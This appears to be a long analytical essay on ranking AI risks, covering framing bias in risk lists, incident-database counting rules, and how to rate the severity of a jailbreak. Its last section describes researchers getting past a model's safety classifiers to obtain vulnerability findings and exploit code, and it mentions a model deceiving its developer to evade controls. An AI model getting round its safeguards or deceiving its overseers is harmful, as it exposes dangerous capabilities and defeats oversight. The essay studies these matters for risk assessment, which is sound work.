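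Question order also seems to matter. People who saw the IBM probability question first gave average answers of 22% and 14% under the two wordings, while the wording made no difference to the average answers of people who saw it later. This was a follow-up analysis, and only one of its two tests met the strict standard that Ding and Feldman had set. Still, it suggests that a result from a single question may not carry over to a survey with dozens.

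The job question is the closest to an AI risk survey, because people had some relevant evidence. They knew that 10 of 100 applicants would get an offer and had read part of a recommendation letter. Of the eleven effects, Ding and Feldman classed only the difference in average estimates on this question as consistent with the original. The wording also changed how many people answered close to the many-way equal share, but by less than in the original. So the wording can still affect people who have some evidence, even if greater knowledge helps.

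Neither asking for a probability range nor designing the questionnaire carefully works well as a remedy. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same bias when people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of one number. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) found in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* that anchoring persisted even with a carefully designed questionnaire.

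### Budgets that follow the headings

People favor equal shares when they divide money as well as when they assign probabilities. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) treats the two as the same kind of task, because in both a person divides a limited amount among a fixed set of options.

Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein illustrate this in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice* with two companies' savings plans. The first offers domestic stocks, international stocks and bonds. The second offers stocks, domestic bonds and international bonds. Employees who split their money equally among the three categories end up with two thirds in stocks at the first company and two thirds in bonds at the second. The paper cites earlier work that found this pattern in laboratories and in the field, including in how corporations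 allocate capital.

A research funder could do the same with AI risks. Suppose it splits $12 million evenly among the headings on its application form. If the headings are "misuse", "malfunctions" and "systemic risks", misuse gets $4 million. If the form instead divides misuse into cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud, there are five headings and misuse gets $7.2 million in total.

Grouping can also affect choices when people must pick only one option. Tannenbaum and colleagues let 299 people pick one charity, book, film or magazine from a menu of six. The menu listed three options on separate lines and the other three together on one line, but everyone could see and choose any of the six. For charities, 85% chose an animal charity when the animal charities had separate lines, compared with 53% when they shared one. The average difference across the four menus was 36 percentage points.

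Their later experiments suggest this happened because people read the grouping as information about which options others usually choose. A reader who sees five lines on cyberattacks and one on loss of human influence may likewise conclude that experts worry more about cyberattacks. That inference is sensible if the compilers gave more lines to the more worrying risks, but not if they gave cyberattacks five lines because the subject is easier to divide.

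The evidence on grouped choices is mixed. In a well-known study, people spread their choices of candy over the bowls it came in. Ding and Feldman report that Reichelson and colleagues could not reproduce the result in 2017, but Li and Feldman did in 2024. A funder's budget may not follow the headings exactly, but the funder can easily check whether the money is split suspiciously evenly among them.

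### A simple model with numbers

Clemen and Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe a stated probability as a mixture of what a person really believes and an equal share for every category. In a simple version with n categories, the stated probability of category i is

pᵢ = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × bᵢ

where bᵢ is the person's real belief and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the equal share. Someone with w = 0 reports exactly what they believe. Someone with w = 1 ignores everything except the number of categories.

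Suppose an expert has to say what will cause the next AI incident that costs at least a billion dollars, and only one cause counts. The list has four entries, so each starts with a share of 25%. The expert believes that the chance of a cyberattack is 30% but, with a w of 0.4, states 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 30% = 28%. If the compiler then splits cyberattacks into three lines, the list has six entries, and each starts with a share of 16.7%.

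| Entry | Real belief | Stated, cyberattacks whole | Stated, cyberattacks split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 40% | 34% | 30.7% |
| Cyberattacks in total | 30% | 28% | 38.0% |
| using an open-weight model | 15% | | 15.7% |
| using a jailbroken model | 9% | | 12.1% |
| using a stolen model | 6% | | 10.3% |
| Trading accidents | 20% | 22% | 18.7% |
| Everything else | 10% | 16% | 12.7% |

When cyberattacks are a single category, the risks are in the right order, although the numbers are too close together. Splitting the category raises the total for cyberattacks by ten points and puts it above fraud, even though the expert believes fraud is more likely. But a reader who doesn't add up the separate lines will see every kind of cyberattack ranked below trading accidents. The split can therefore lead an organization to spend too much or too little on cyberattacks, depending on whether it adds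 up the lines.

In general, splitting one of n entries into k parts raises its stated total by

w × (k − 1)(n − 1) / [n(n + k − 1)]

which is 0.4 × 6/24, or ten percentage points, in the example. The formula applies however likely the hazard is, and ten points matter much more to a rare hazard than to a common one. An expert with the same w who believes that a hazard has a 1% chance will state 4.6% on a list of ten entries and 2.6% on a list of twenty. Most of that number comes from the length of the list.

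Dividing the difference between two groups' average answers by the difference between their equal shares gives a rough estimate of w. For Ding and Feldman's averages, the estimate is about 0.04 for the IBM question, 0.08 for lacrosse, 0.15 for the hottest day, 0.31 for the job offer and 0.47 for the weekday question. The Stanford doctors' answers for everything outside gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy give about 0.57. An average of these estimates would mean little, since they differ by a factor of more than ten.

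The lowest figures are probably too low. They are based on the assumption that people who read the two-way wording thought of two possibilities, and many clearly didn't. In the IBM and lacrosse questions, about 41% of those who read that wording answered within five points of the many-way equal share. The doctors' figure may be too high, because the longer list also reminded them of diseases they might have overlooked.

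Under the model, researchers can correct for the bias by randomly splitting a panel in half and having each half rate one version of the list. In the example, the equal share for cyberattacks as a whole rises from 25% to 50% and the stated total rises by 10 points, so w is 10/25, or 0.4. Removing the equal share's contribution from the original answer gives (28% − 0.4 × 25%) / 0.6 = 30%, which is the expert's real belief. Clemen and Ulu propose a different correction, which uses sums and differences of stated probabilities and reduced the bias in preliminary tests.

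Such corrections assume that w is the same for every entry. Fox and Clemen found that knowledge weakens the bias, so this assumption is doubtful for AI risks. An expert can look up how often a jailbreak class works, but has little evidence about gradual disempowerment and will probably rely more on the equal share. The rating of gradual disempowerment would then depend more on the number of other entries. The model also covers only lists whose probabilities must add up to 100%, so it doesn't apply when experts score each risk from 1 to 5.

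### Rules that other fields use

The National Research Council's *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (2011) adopts Morgan and colleagues' criteria for the categories in a risk ranking. The categories should cover every relevant risk without overlapping, and they should be similar enough for raters to judge them all by the same attributes. They should also fit the laws and programs that the organization works with. A ranking exercise can usually handle 15 to 30 categories.

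These criteria can conflict. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked 31 environmental problems, defined mainly by its own laws and programs. According to *Comparative Risk Projects* (Konisky, 1999), this made the ranking easy to compare with the agency's budget. But the agency's science advisers objected that the list mixed pollutants, such as those in drinking water, with sources, such as mining waste, and groups of people, such as workers. The agency also had not dealt with double counting. A list of AI risks organized by a company's departments would have the same advantage and probably the same faults.

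The Food and Drug Administration had a similar problem when it asked for help ranking the products it regulates. It proposed 28 categories, which mostly followed the structure of its five product centers. The National Research Council's committee warned that the categories differed in how specific they were and that this could obscure the value of the ranking. The committee also pointed out that the agency usually acts on one product at a time, so it can't use a ranking of any broad categories to identify which action would reduce risk the most.

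Choosing categories involves value judgments, as Morgan and colleagues point out. The environmental rankings that Konisky compares include one from Arizona that listed farmworkers' exposure to pesticides separately and rated it low. A ranking by the Environmental Protection Agency's office for the Pacific Northwest had one line for all pesticides and rated it high. Both ratings could be right, because the places differ. But each member of a small group can face a high risk while the group accounts for few of the total cases. Giving the group its own line makes its situation visible but may also place it near the bottom of the list. Statistics can't determine whether that is fair to its members. A compiler who considers a separate line for AI's effects on children faces the same choice.

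Konisky found no two projects that used the same list of problems. Vermont ranked outdoor air pollution as one problem and put it fourth. Arizona divided it into fine particles, hazardous pollutants and other pollutants, and rated them high, medium and low. To compare such lists, he recommends merging categories only as far as the comparison requires, because merging hides the worst component. He rates each merged category in two ways, by the highest rating among its parts and by their average. Arizona's outdoor air is rated high by the first method and medium by the second.

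The US National Center for Health Statistics uses a fixed rule to handle overlap between causes of death. It marks some causes on a standard list as rankable, and if it ranks a broad cause, it doesn't rank the parts. For example, it ranks cancer but not lung cancer, and accidents but not car crashes. It also doesn't rank headings for leftovers, such as those that begin with "Other", or the very broad heading "major cardiovascular diseases", which includes both heart disease and stroke.

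The rule keeps a category and its subcategory from being ranked against each other, but it doesn't make the categories equally broad. Cancer, which includes many diseases, gets one line, while diseases of the heart and blood vessels get several. The convention usefully keeps the ranking stable from year to year, but someone who mainly wants to know about lung cancer has to look at the more detailed categories beneath it.

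A parent category and its child can also be listed separately if the child is removed from the parent. Our World in Data wanted to show drug overdoses separately from accidents, which normally include them, so it took overdoses out of the accident category and listed both. This avoids counting anyone twice, provided that the broader category's label makes clear what was removed.

Computer security offers a closer parallel to AI. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, is a catalog of the kinds of mistakes that make software vulnerable. It sorts most weaknesses into four levels of abstraction, called pillar, class, base and variant. A class may cover any failure to keep a program within its area of memory. A base is more specific, such as writing data past the end of that area, and usually suggests how to detect and prevent the mistake. A variant is tied to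 a particular technology or situation.

MITRE also publishes a yearly Top 25 of the most dangerous weaknesses, scored by how often they occur in reported vulnerabilities and how severe those vulnerabilities are. Scoring by frequency favors broad entries. In 2019 the class for memory errors came first, while one of its children, writing past the end of memory, came twelfth. By 2021 the child was first and the class had fallen to seventeenth. Much of the change happened because analysts filed vulnerabilities under more specific entries, so it is weak evidence about whether programmers had started to make different mistakes.

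Analysts need enough detail to use specific entries. A vulnerability report that mentions only a "memory error" can be assigned to the class but not to any narrower entry within it. Reports about AI are often just as vague, so many would not fit anywhere in a list with only narrow entries.

### Regrouping a mixed AI list

Suppose a funder wants to rank seven entries by the harm they could do over the next 25 years: cyberattacks, malware, AI-enabled fraud, jailbreaks that hide a request inside fiction, noisy training data, gradual disempowerment and "other misuse".

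An organization ranking risks first has to decide what kind of thing each line of its list will describe. Morgan and colleagues advise most organizations to start from the release of a pollutant or from an initiating event, and then to adjust. For AI, a workable equivalent is the event or change that directly harms people, such as a cyberattack or a missed diagnosis. Raters then judge the same kind of thing on every line. However, the risks to any one group of people are spread across the list, so a hospital regulator would have to gather the ones that concern it from several places.

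Mechanisms and background conditions then become notes under the lines they contribute to. The jailbreaks go under both cyberattacks and fraud, and noisy training data goes under a new line for missed diagnoses. The fault-tree results support this arrangement, since extra detail changed people's judgments less than extra branches did. But a team working on jailbreaks can no longer see the full benefit of its work in one place. If the funder also pays for technical fixes, it needs a separate list that ranks mechanisms only against other mechanisms.

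The next step is to deal with risks that are part of other risks on the list. Malware is part of cyberattacks, so it becomes a note under that line. If the funder has a program on malware, it can follow Our World in Data and use two lines, "malware" and "cyberattacks without malware". The extra line helps that program, but raters start from an equal share for each line, so it also gives cyberattacks as a whole a second share.

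The remaining lines should be roughly similar in breadth. Redelmeier and colleagues likewise advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities that are similarly specific. Konisky's rule that merging should go only as far as the comparison requires is a sensible limit for splitting too, since the compiler could otherwise keep dividing forever.

Gradual disempowerment is hard to split into lines that don't overlap. Its four steps form a chain, so a world that reaches the last step has also gone through the others, and four separate lines would count that world four times. Lines for the economy, culture and the state would overlap too, because people could lose influence over all three together. For a ranking, it is safer to use one line with a definite end point, such as "by 2050, most democracies can't take back major decisions that they have handed to AI". This line leaves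 out milder losses of influence, which may be more likely and easier to prevent. If those matter to the funder, it can add a line for countries that lose some influence but don't reach the end point.

"Other misuse" stays on the list so that the probabilities cover everything, but it gets no rank. Raters should write down what they think it contains before they estimate its probability, since people neglect unnamed possibilities. This may raise their estimate too far, as unpacking a category usually does. If the category still has a large probability, it should be split into named hazards before anyone uses the ranking, because a funder can't do much about a hazard that hasn't been identified.

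| Original entry | Place on the new list | What the change loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Own line | Differences between kinds of attack |
| Malware | Note under cyberattacks | Its own rank |
| AI-enabled fraud | Own line | Differences between kinds of fraud |
| Jailbreaks that use fiction | Note under cyberattacks and fraud | The total benefit of fixing them |
| Noisy training data | Note under missed diagnoses | Its effects outside medicine |
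| Gradual disempowerment | Own line with an end point | Milder losses of influence |
| Other misuse | Reported without a rank | A place in the order of priorities |

A real list would be longer, and 15 to 30 lines is a reasonable target. A shorter list groups more risks into each line, while raters tire and rush through a longer one. The funder should count the lines under each heading, because a heading with many lines may attract money for that reason alone. Teams competing for the money have an incentive to split their own subject into more lines, so someone with no stake in the result should decide on the lines before the ratings begin. That person will often know less about the hazards than the teams do and will need their advice on which ones overlap.

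Even a careful compiler will find more than one defensible way to group risks. Morgan and colleagues think it would be useful to rank risks under several groupings, but they doubt that agencies have the resources or the patience, and suggest that others in society might do it instead. A less demanding option is to give a random half of the raters a different grouping and check whether the order changes. Each grouping then gets only half as many ratings, so a small panel may not be able to tell an effect of the grouping from ordinary disagreement.

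## Using incident records as evidence

Once the list of risks is final, raters need evidence about each one, and counts of past incidents are the easiest to find. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system contributed to harm or, in some schemes, nearly did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that there is no agreed definition. Each database also has its own rule for separating one incident from the next, so two databases can report different totals for the same events.

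### What each database counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that editors compile from submitted reports, mostly news articles. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as a specific event or traceable episode in which an AI system helped cause alleged harm or near harm. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

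The database also distinguishes incidents from reports, so a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's finding about the same event is added to the existing record. In January 2025 it held 869 incidents, drawn from 4,406 media reports (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Model Risk Catalog*). That is about five reports per incident, so counting reports would give extra weight to the incidents journalists covered most.

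Series of similar events are harder to handle. If a new event involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms, editors can file it as a variant of the known incident. They can also record a coordinated campaign as one incident. An event within the campaign can have its own record as well if, for example, its victim or date is separately documented. The guide warns editors not to create a record for every post, image or target.

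Near misses count as incidents in this database only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice is an incident, but a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down usually isn't. Editors record hazards that haven't led to an incident separately, as "issues".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines incidents differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI leads to actual harm. Events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't, including near misses, are hazards. The interrupted bank scam is therefore a hazard in the OECD's database but an incident in the other. The phrase "series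 of events" also allows several small incidents to count together as a serious one.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor applies these definitions automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, as of September 2025, a news service groups articles about the same happening into an event. Language models then classify each event and its articles as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If the articles' labels disagree with the event's, the event takes the most common label among the articles, so the way journalists describe an event can determine whether it counts as harm.

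The monitor then compares the summary of each new event with the ten most similar existing summaries, and a language model decides whether they belong together. New articles can be added to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to form a separate event, so a long-running story can produce several entries.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a standard form for people and organizations that report incidents directly. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, including the type of harm and a severity level from "hazard" to "disaster". The number of people affected is optional, so a report about one person and a report about a million people can count equally in a tally of incidents. The form has no field for whether someone has already reported the same event.

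| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | OECD reporting form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | Event or traceable episode | Cluster of news articles | Submitted report |
| Repeated reports | Join the existing record | Join for four days, then may form a new event | No field for linking them |
| Series of events | Variant, campaign record or separate records | Software groups similar summaries | Can be one incident |
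| Near miss | Incident, if an outside factor prevented harm | Hazard | Hazard |
| Hazard without an event | Issue | Hazard, if the news covers it | Hazard |

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its records, and so its counting unit, from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it uses a language model to classify 1,600 of the database's incidents by risk, cause and severity. Agreement between the tracker and the database is therefore not independent confirmation. The developers have checked samples of the classifications but haven't completed a systematic validation.

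### What companies must report by law

Legal definitions are narrower, because they decide when a company has to act. The European Union's AI Act recognizes four kinds of "serious incident":

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that all four categories of serious incident in the EU AI Act require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the Act's rules on systemic risk into procedures, including incident reporting. It singles out cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

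California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires reports of "critical safety incidents". The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, qualifies only if harm follows. Gomez and colleagues identify one trigger that needs no confirmed harm, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The law's thresholds for catastrophic risk are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users, which would fall below both thresholds.

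Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has a working rule for adding up small events. SB 53 refers to "a single incident", and the AI Act mentions effects that spread at scale without explaining how to combine them. EU rules do require banks and other financial firms to combine related computer failures that have the same root cause. The opposite problem is that some events matter before much harm is visible. The World Health Organization addresses this by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox.

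The legal texts may have changed since Gomez and colleagues wrote in April 2026, so companies should check the current versions. If the reporting triggers stay roughly as they are, legal reports will mostly describe sudden harms with an identifiable cause. They will include few near misses and slow harms, however often these occur.

### One episode, one entry or hundreds

Gomez and colleagues discuss how people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make fake images of others without their consent. At the peak, Grok generated about 6,700 such images an hour, or about 160,000 a day at that rate.

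The AI Incident Database's rules allow a single record for the whole episode, with extra records for victims whose cases are separately documented. The OECD monitor might have several entries, because two months of news coverage span fifteen four-day periods and the software may not recognize every later article as part of the same story. A database could have hundreds of entries if it kept one record per victim, or millions if it kept one per image.

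As a hypothetical example of how this affects a table of the most frequent risks, suppose a database contains 144 other incidents and the episode has 300 documented victims.

| Type of incident | One record for the episode | One record per victim |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 60 (41%) | 60 (14%) |
| Driving accidents | 40 (28%) | 40 (9%) |
| False citations in court filings | 30 (21%) | 30 (7%) |
| Sexual deepfakes | 15 (10%) | 314 (71%) |

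Deepfakes move from last place to first, and the share for fraud falls by two thirds even though the amount of fraud has not changed. If the editors also split each fraud operation by victim, fraud might return to the top. A ranking by frequency is therefore meaningful only if the editors apply the same rule to every category, and even then a different rule could change the order.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists deepfake video generation as the most common purpose of the systems involved in incidents. The Initiative also reports that systems for generating video, voices or images account for around half of all reported incidents, and that the share involving fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025. These figures are useful for finding cases to study, but they don't show that deepfakes cause half of AI's harm, or that a given use of an image generator is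 more dangerous than a given use of a medical model.

Combining events doesn't settle how severe they are. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single Grok image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, and that millions of them together reach 4 or 5. But when they applied the scale's numerical criteria to the whole episode, it didn't reach 4 in any category of harm. The criteria don't account well for distress or loss of dignity, and they include no way to combine moderate scores from several categories. The score therefore depends on whether the rater follows the criteria or a general impression.

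Software security has a stricter counting rule. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives a separate identifier to each flaw that developers can fix independently. Log4Shell has one identifier, even though attackers used it against many organizations. When the first fix proved incomplete, the remaining flaw got a second identifier.

Under a similar rule, the Grok episode might count as two flaws, one in a model that accepts such requests and one in a website that publishes the results. Engineers could use that count to see how many repairs to make, but it would be the same for ten victims as for ten thousand. The rule also requires flaws that can be repaired separately, which are hard to identify when the problem is that a whole profession is becoming more dependent on AI.

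### What developers and researchers name, and what the records contain

Rao and colleagues compared recorded incidents with the risks that AI developers and researchers write about. They took the developers' risks from model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of about 461,000 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections were empty templates or copies. They took the researchers' risks from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which then listed 967. They sorted the incidents and both sets of risks into the repository's seven domains.

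Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the risks that developers mentioned and 27% of recorded incidents. Technical failures and limitations made up 37% and 24%. The other five domains show larger relative differences:

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
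| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups pay too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which depend on human behavior that is hard to predict. The evidence that developers neglect malicious use is fairly strong, since the gap is more than fivefold. The gap for researchers is only five percentage points, and differences in counting could easily produce it.

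The three columns count different things. The developers' column counts all 37,401 mentions of a risk, even when one developer copied another's text. Rao and colleagues justify this by noting that the same harm can also appear in several news reports. But the AI Incident Database merges those reports into one incident, so the columns treat repetition differently. The researchers' column partly reflects how finely each framework divides a subject.

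The sorting also has some error. A language model classified the developers' risks and the incidents, and when Rao and colleagues tested it on the hand-sorted repository, its domain labels matched the existing ones 83% of the time. The incident data are also old. The MIT tracker has 1,600 incidents, nearly twice as many as the study used.

The last two rows are the most interesting for ranking broad hazards. Researchers' interest in socioeconomic and environmental harm is more than four times its share of incidents. Rao and colleagues call this focus forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear and get less news coverage. That may be right, but the gap would look the same if researchers were exaggerating these hazards.

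### Why slow, diffuse hazards leave few records

Part of the shortage comes from the rules. If a study finds a statistical disparity but doesn't identify individual events, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file it as an issue rather than an incident. A study showing that hiring algorithms slightly disadvantage millions of applicants may therefore not count as an incident, even though an algorithm's unfair rejection of one named applicant can. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) also discusses patterns of incidents that editors are unsure how to index.

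Even when a harm has a victim, it may be impossible to show that AI caused it. Gomez and colleagues cite psychological harm from chatbots, where nobody can say what would have happened without a particular conversation. They call such harms "standing conditions" because they continue at a low level across a large population and have no clear beginning or end. The OECD's hazard category doesn't fit them, since the harm is already happening.

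According to OpenAI, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. This figure doesn't measure how many of them would have had the same problems without ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT made the problems worse for even 1% of them, that would be about 5,000 people, several times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database.

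Incentives reduce the number of records further. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, argue that companies have little reason to admit harms that could expose them to lawsuits or bad publicity. Members of the public often don't report harm, partly because they don't know AI was involved. Atherton and McGregor add that the database probably has too few harms from inside private organizations or from routine administration, and too many that come from rich countries, involve famous companies or were reported in English-language news.

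How much a low count should change a rating depends on how likely that count would be if the hazard were large. Suppose a rater thinks a hazard is equally likely to be large or small, then finds only a few incidents. The chances in this table are invented.

| Hazard | Chance of few records if large | Chance of few records if small | Rater's new probability that it is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving cars | 5% | 95% | 5% |
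| Office workers slowly losing skills | 90% | 98% | 48% |

Police and journalists notice crashes, so a shortage of crash records is good evidence that crashes are rare. Hardly anyone would file a report about a gradual loss of skill, so a shortage of records about it barely changes the estimate of that risk. The shortage is no reason to rate the risk highly either, so the rating has to rest on other evidence.

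A rising number of incidents doesn't show that the average AI system has become more dangerous. An OECD analysis of the monitor's data found that the number of incidents was rising but their share of all AI-related news events was stable. Growth in AI use and in news coverage could explain much of the increase. To estimate how dangerous the average system is, an analyst would need to divide the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven or patients diagnosed, and few records include one.

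### The traces a broad hazard should leave

Even where incident records are weak, other evidence can count against a broad hazard. A harm that already affects millions of people should be visible somewhere, even if not as separate incidents. Job losses should appear in employment statistics, and a loss of skills should appear when people work without AI. Gradual disempowerment should have some measurable effects, such as a falling share of decisions that people can still reverse.

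Suppose researchers test the office workers' skills. The test has an 80% chance of finding a decline if the hazard is large and a 10% chance if it is small. A rater who began with a 50% probability of a large hazard should lower it to 18% if the test finds no decline. This is a much bigger change than an almost empty incident database would justify, because the test was likely to detect the harm if it existed.

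People who think a broad hazard is serious should say in advance what they expect to observe, and when. If no result would lower their estimate, they can't present any result as support for it. Timing matters because a hazard expected to begin in 2035 may not have left any trace yet. Its early steps might have, and if forecasters claim that those steps are already under way, a rater can check.

Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring standing conditions the way banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some losses every month and investigates when they rise above a set limit. For AI, a regulator would track the rate, severity or distribution of a harm and respond to abnormal changes. Companies would first have to agree on categories, because OpenAI's measure of mental health risk and Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment potential" in conversations only partly overlap.

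A baseline would also be hard to choose. If the harm was already widespread when monitoring began, a stable rate could hide a serious problem. Comparing people who use AI with similar people who don't would help, but the two groups may differ in other ways, and some technologies may soon have few non-users left.

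## Rating a narrow finding such as a jailbreak

Jailbreaks provide much better evidence than slow hazards do, because a tester can repeat one on demand. People can still disagree completely about how serious a jailbreak is. In June 2026, such a disagreement kept one of the most capable AI models offline for nearly three weeks.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

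Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government issued an export-control directive on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day.

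Anthropic considers the finding minor. In its tests, several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets answers that the classifiers block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific harmful behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors.

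The administration had a broader concern, which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes as a fear that a jailbreak could put offensive cyber capabilities into the wrong hands. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, so any failure of its safeguards could expose those abilities, regardless of what the first people to bypass them asked for. CNAS says the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

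Anthropic and the administration were rating items of different breadth, so both could be right. Anthropic rated one technique and what it had unlocked, while the administration was worried about everything that a failure of the safeguards might unlock. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets through only within that margin is weak evidence that the most dangerous abilities are exposed. Other evidence bears more directly on the administration's worry. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. On June 30, however, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

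"Any failure of the safeguards" is too broad a standard for withdrawing a model. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If any failure justified withdrawal, the government would have to withdraw every model with dangerous underlying abilities. A workable rule has to separate serious failures from trivial ones.

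People don't fully agree on what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

### How the draft severity scale works

After the dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes.

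| Axis | What raters judge | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
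| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work | Already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of clever prompting but produces work a professional hacker would value scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. If only some of the output works and it takes an expert to tell which, the capability gain is lower, because the attacker still needs the expertise to judge it.

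Raters score capability gain first. If it is zero, they stop and give the jailbreak level 0, "informational". Otherwise they add the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 to 4, where 1 is low and 4 is critical. Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each several times more serious than the one below.

Reviewers can raise this provisional result but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough on its own, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is much worse when combined with other unfixed findings. For example, a technique that works on only one vulnerability gets 0 for breadth, but reviewers could still raise its level if that vulnerability is new, critical and in widely used software.

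A minimum level makes sense when developers help to rate flaws in their own products. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complains that developers listen to outside researchers but contest the severity of their findings and set the timetable for fixes on their own. With a minimum level, a developer can't overrule the total, though it can still dispute the four scores behind it. The drawback is that reviewers can correct a score that is too low but not one that is too high.

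### A baseline that moves

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same jailbreak drops from severe to level 0 once other tools can find the flaw, because its rating on the capability gain axis falls. A severity level therefore needs a date, since an old rating may be wrong even if neither the model nor the jailbreak has changed.

The same axis would settle the Fable 5 dispute in Anthropic's favor if weaker models could do everything that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, because the capability gain would be zero and the rating would stop there. Anthropic helped to write a scale on which its own disputed case would then come out as harmless. That doesn't make the axis wrong, since an attacker gains little from a model that only repeats what other tools can do, but it is a good reason for somebody else to compare Fable 5 with the weaker models.

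A moving baseline can also hide a gradual increase in danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep". According to the report, fixed baselines are more consistent but could hold back a careful developer while less careful competitors go ahead.

Suppose ten companies release models in turn, and each model finds 5% more vulnerabilities than the best one before it. A jailbreak of any of these models would not receive a high score for capability gain, because it gives an attacker only a small gain over existing tools. Yet the tenth model finds 63% more vulnerabilities than the best model available at the start. A company's own earlier releases can also lower the score, and several of the models that Anthropic compared with Fable 5 were its own.

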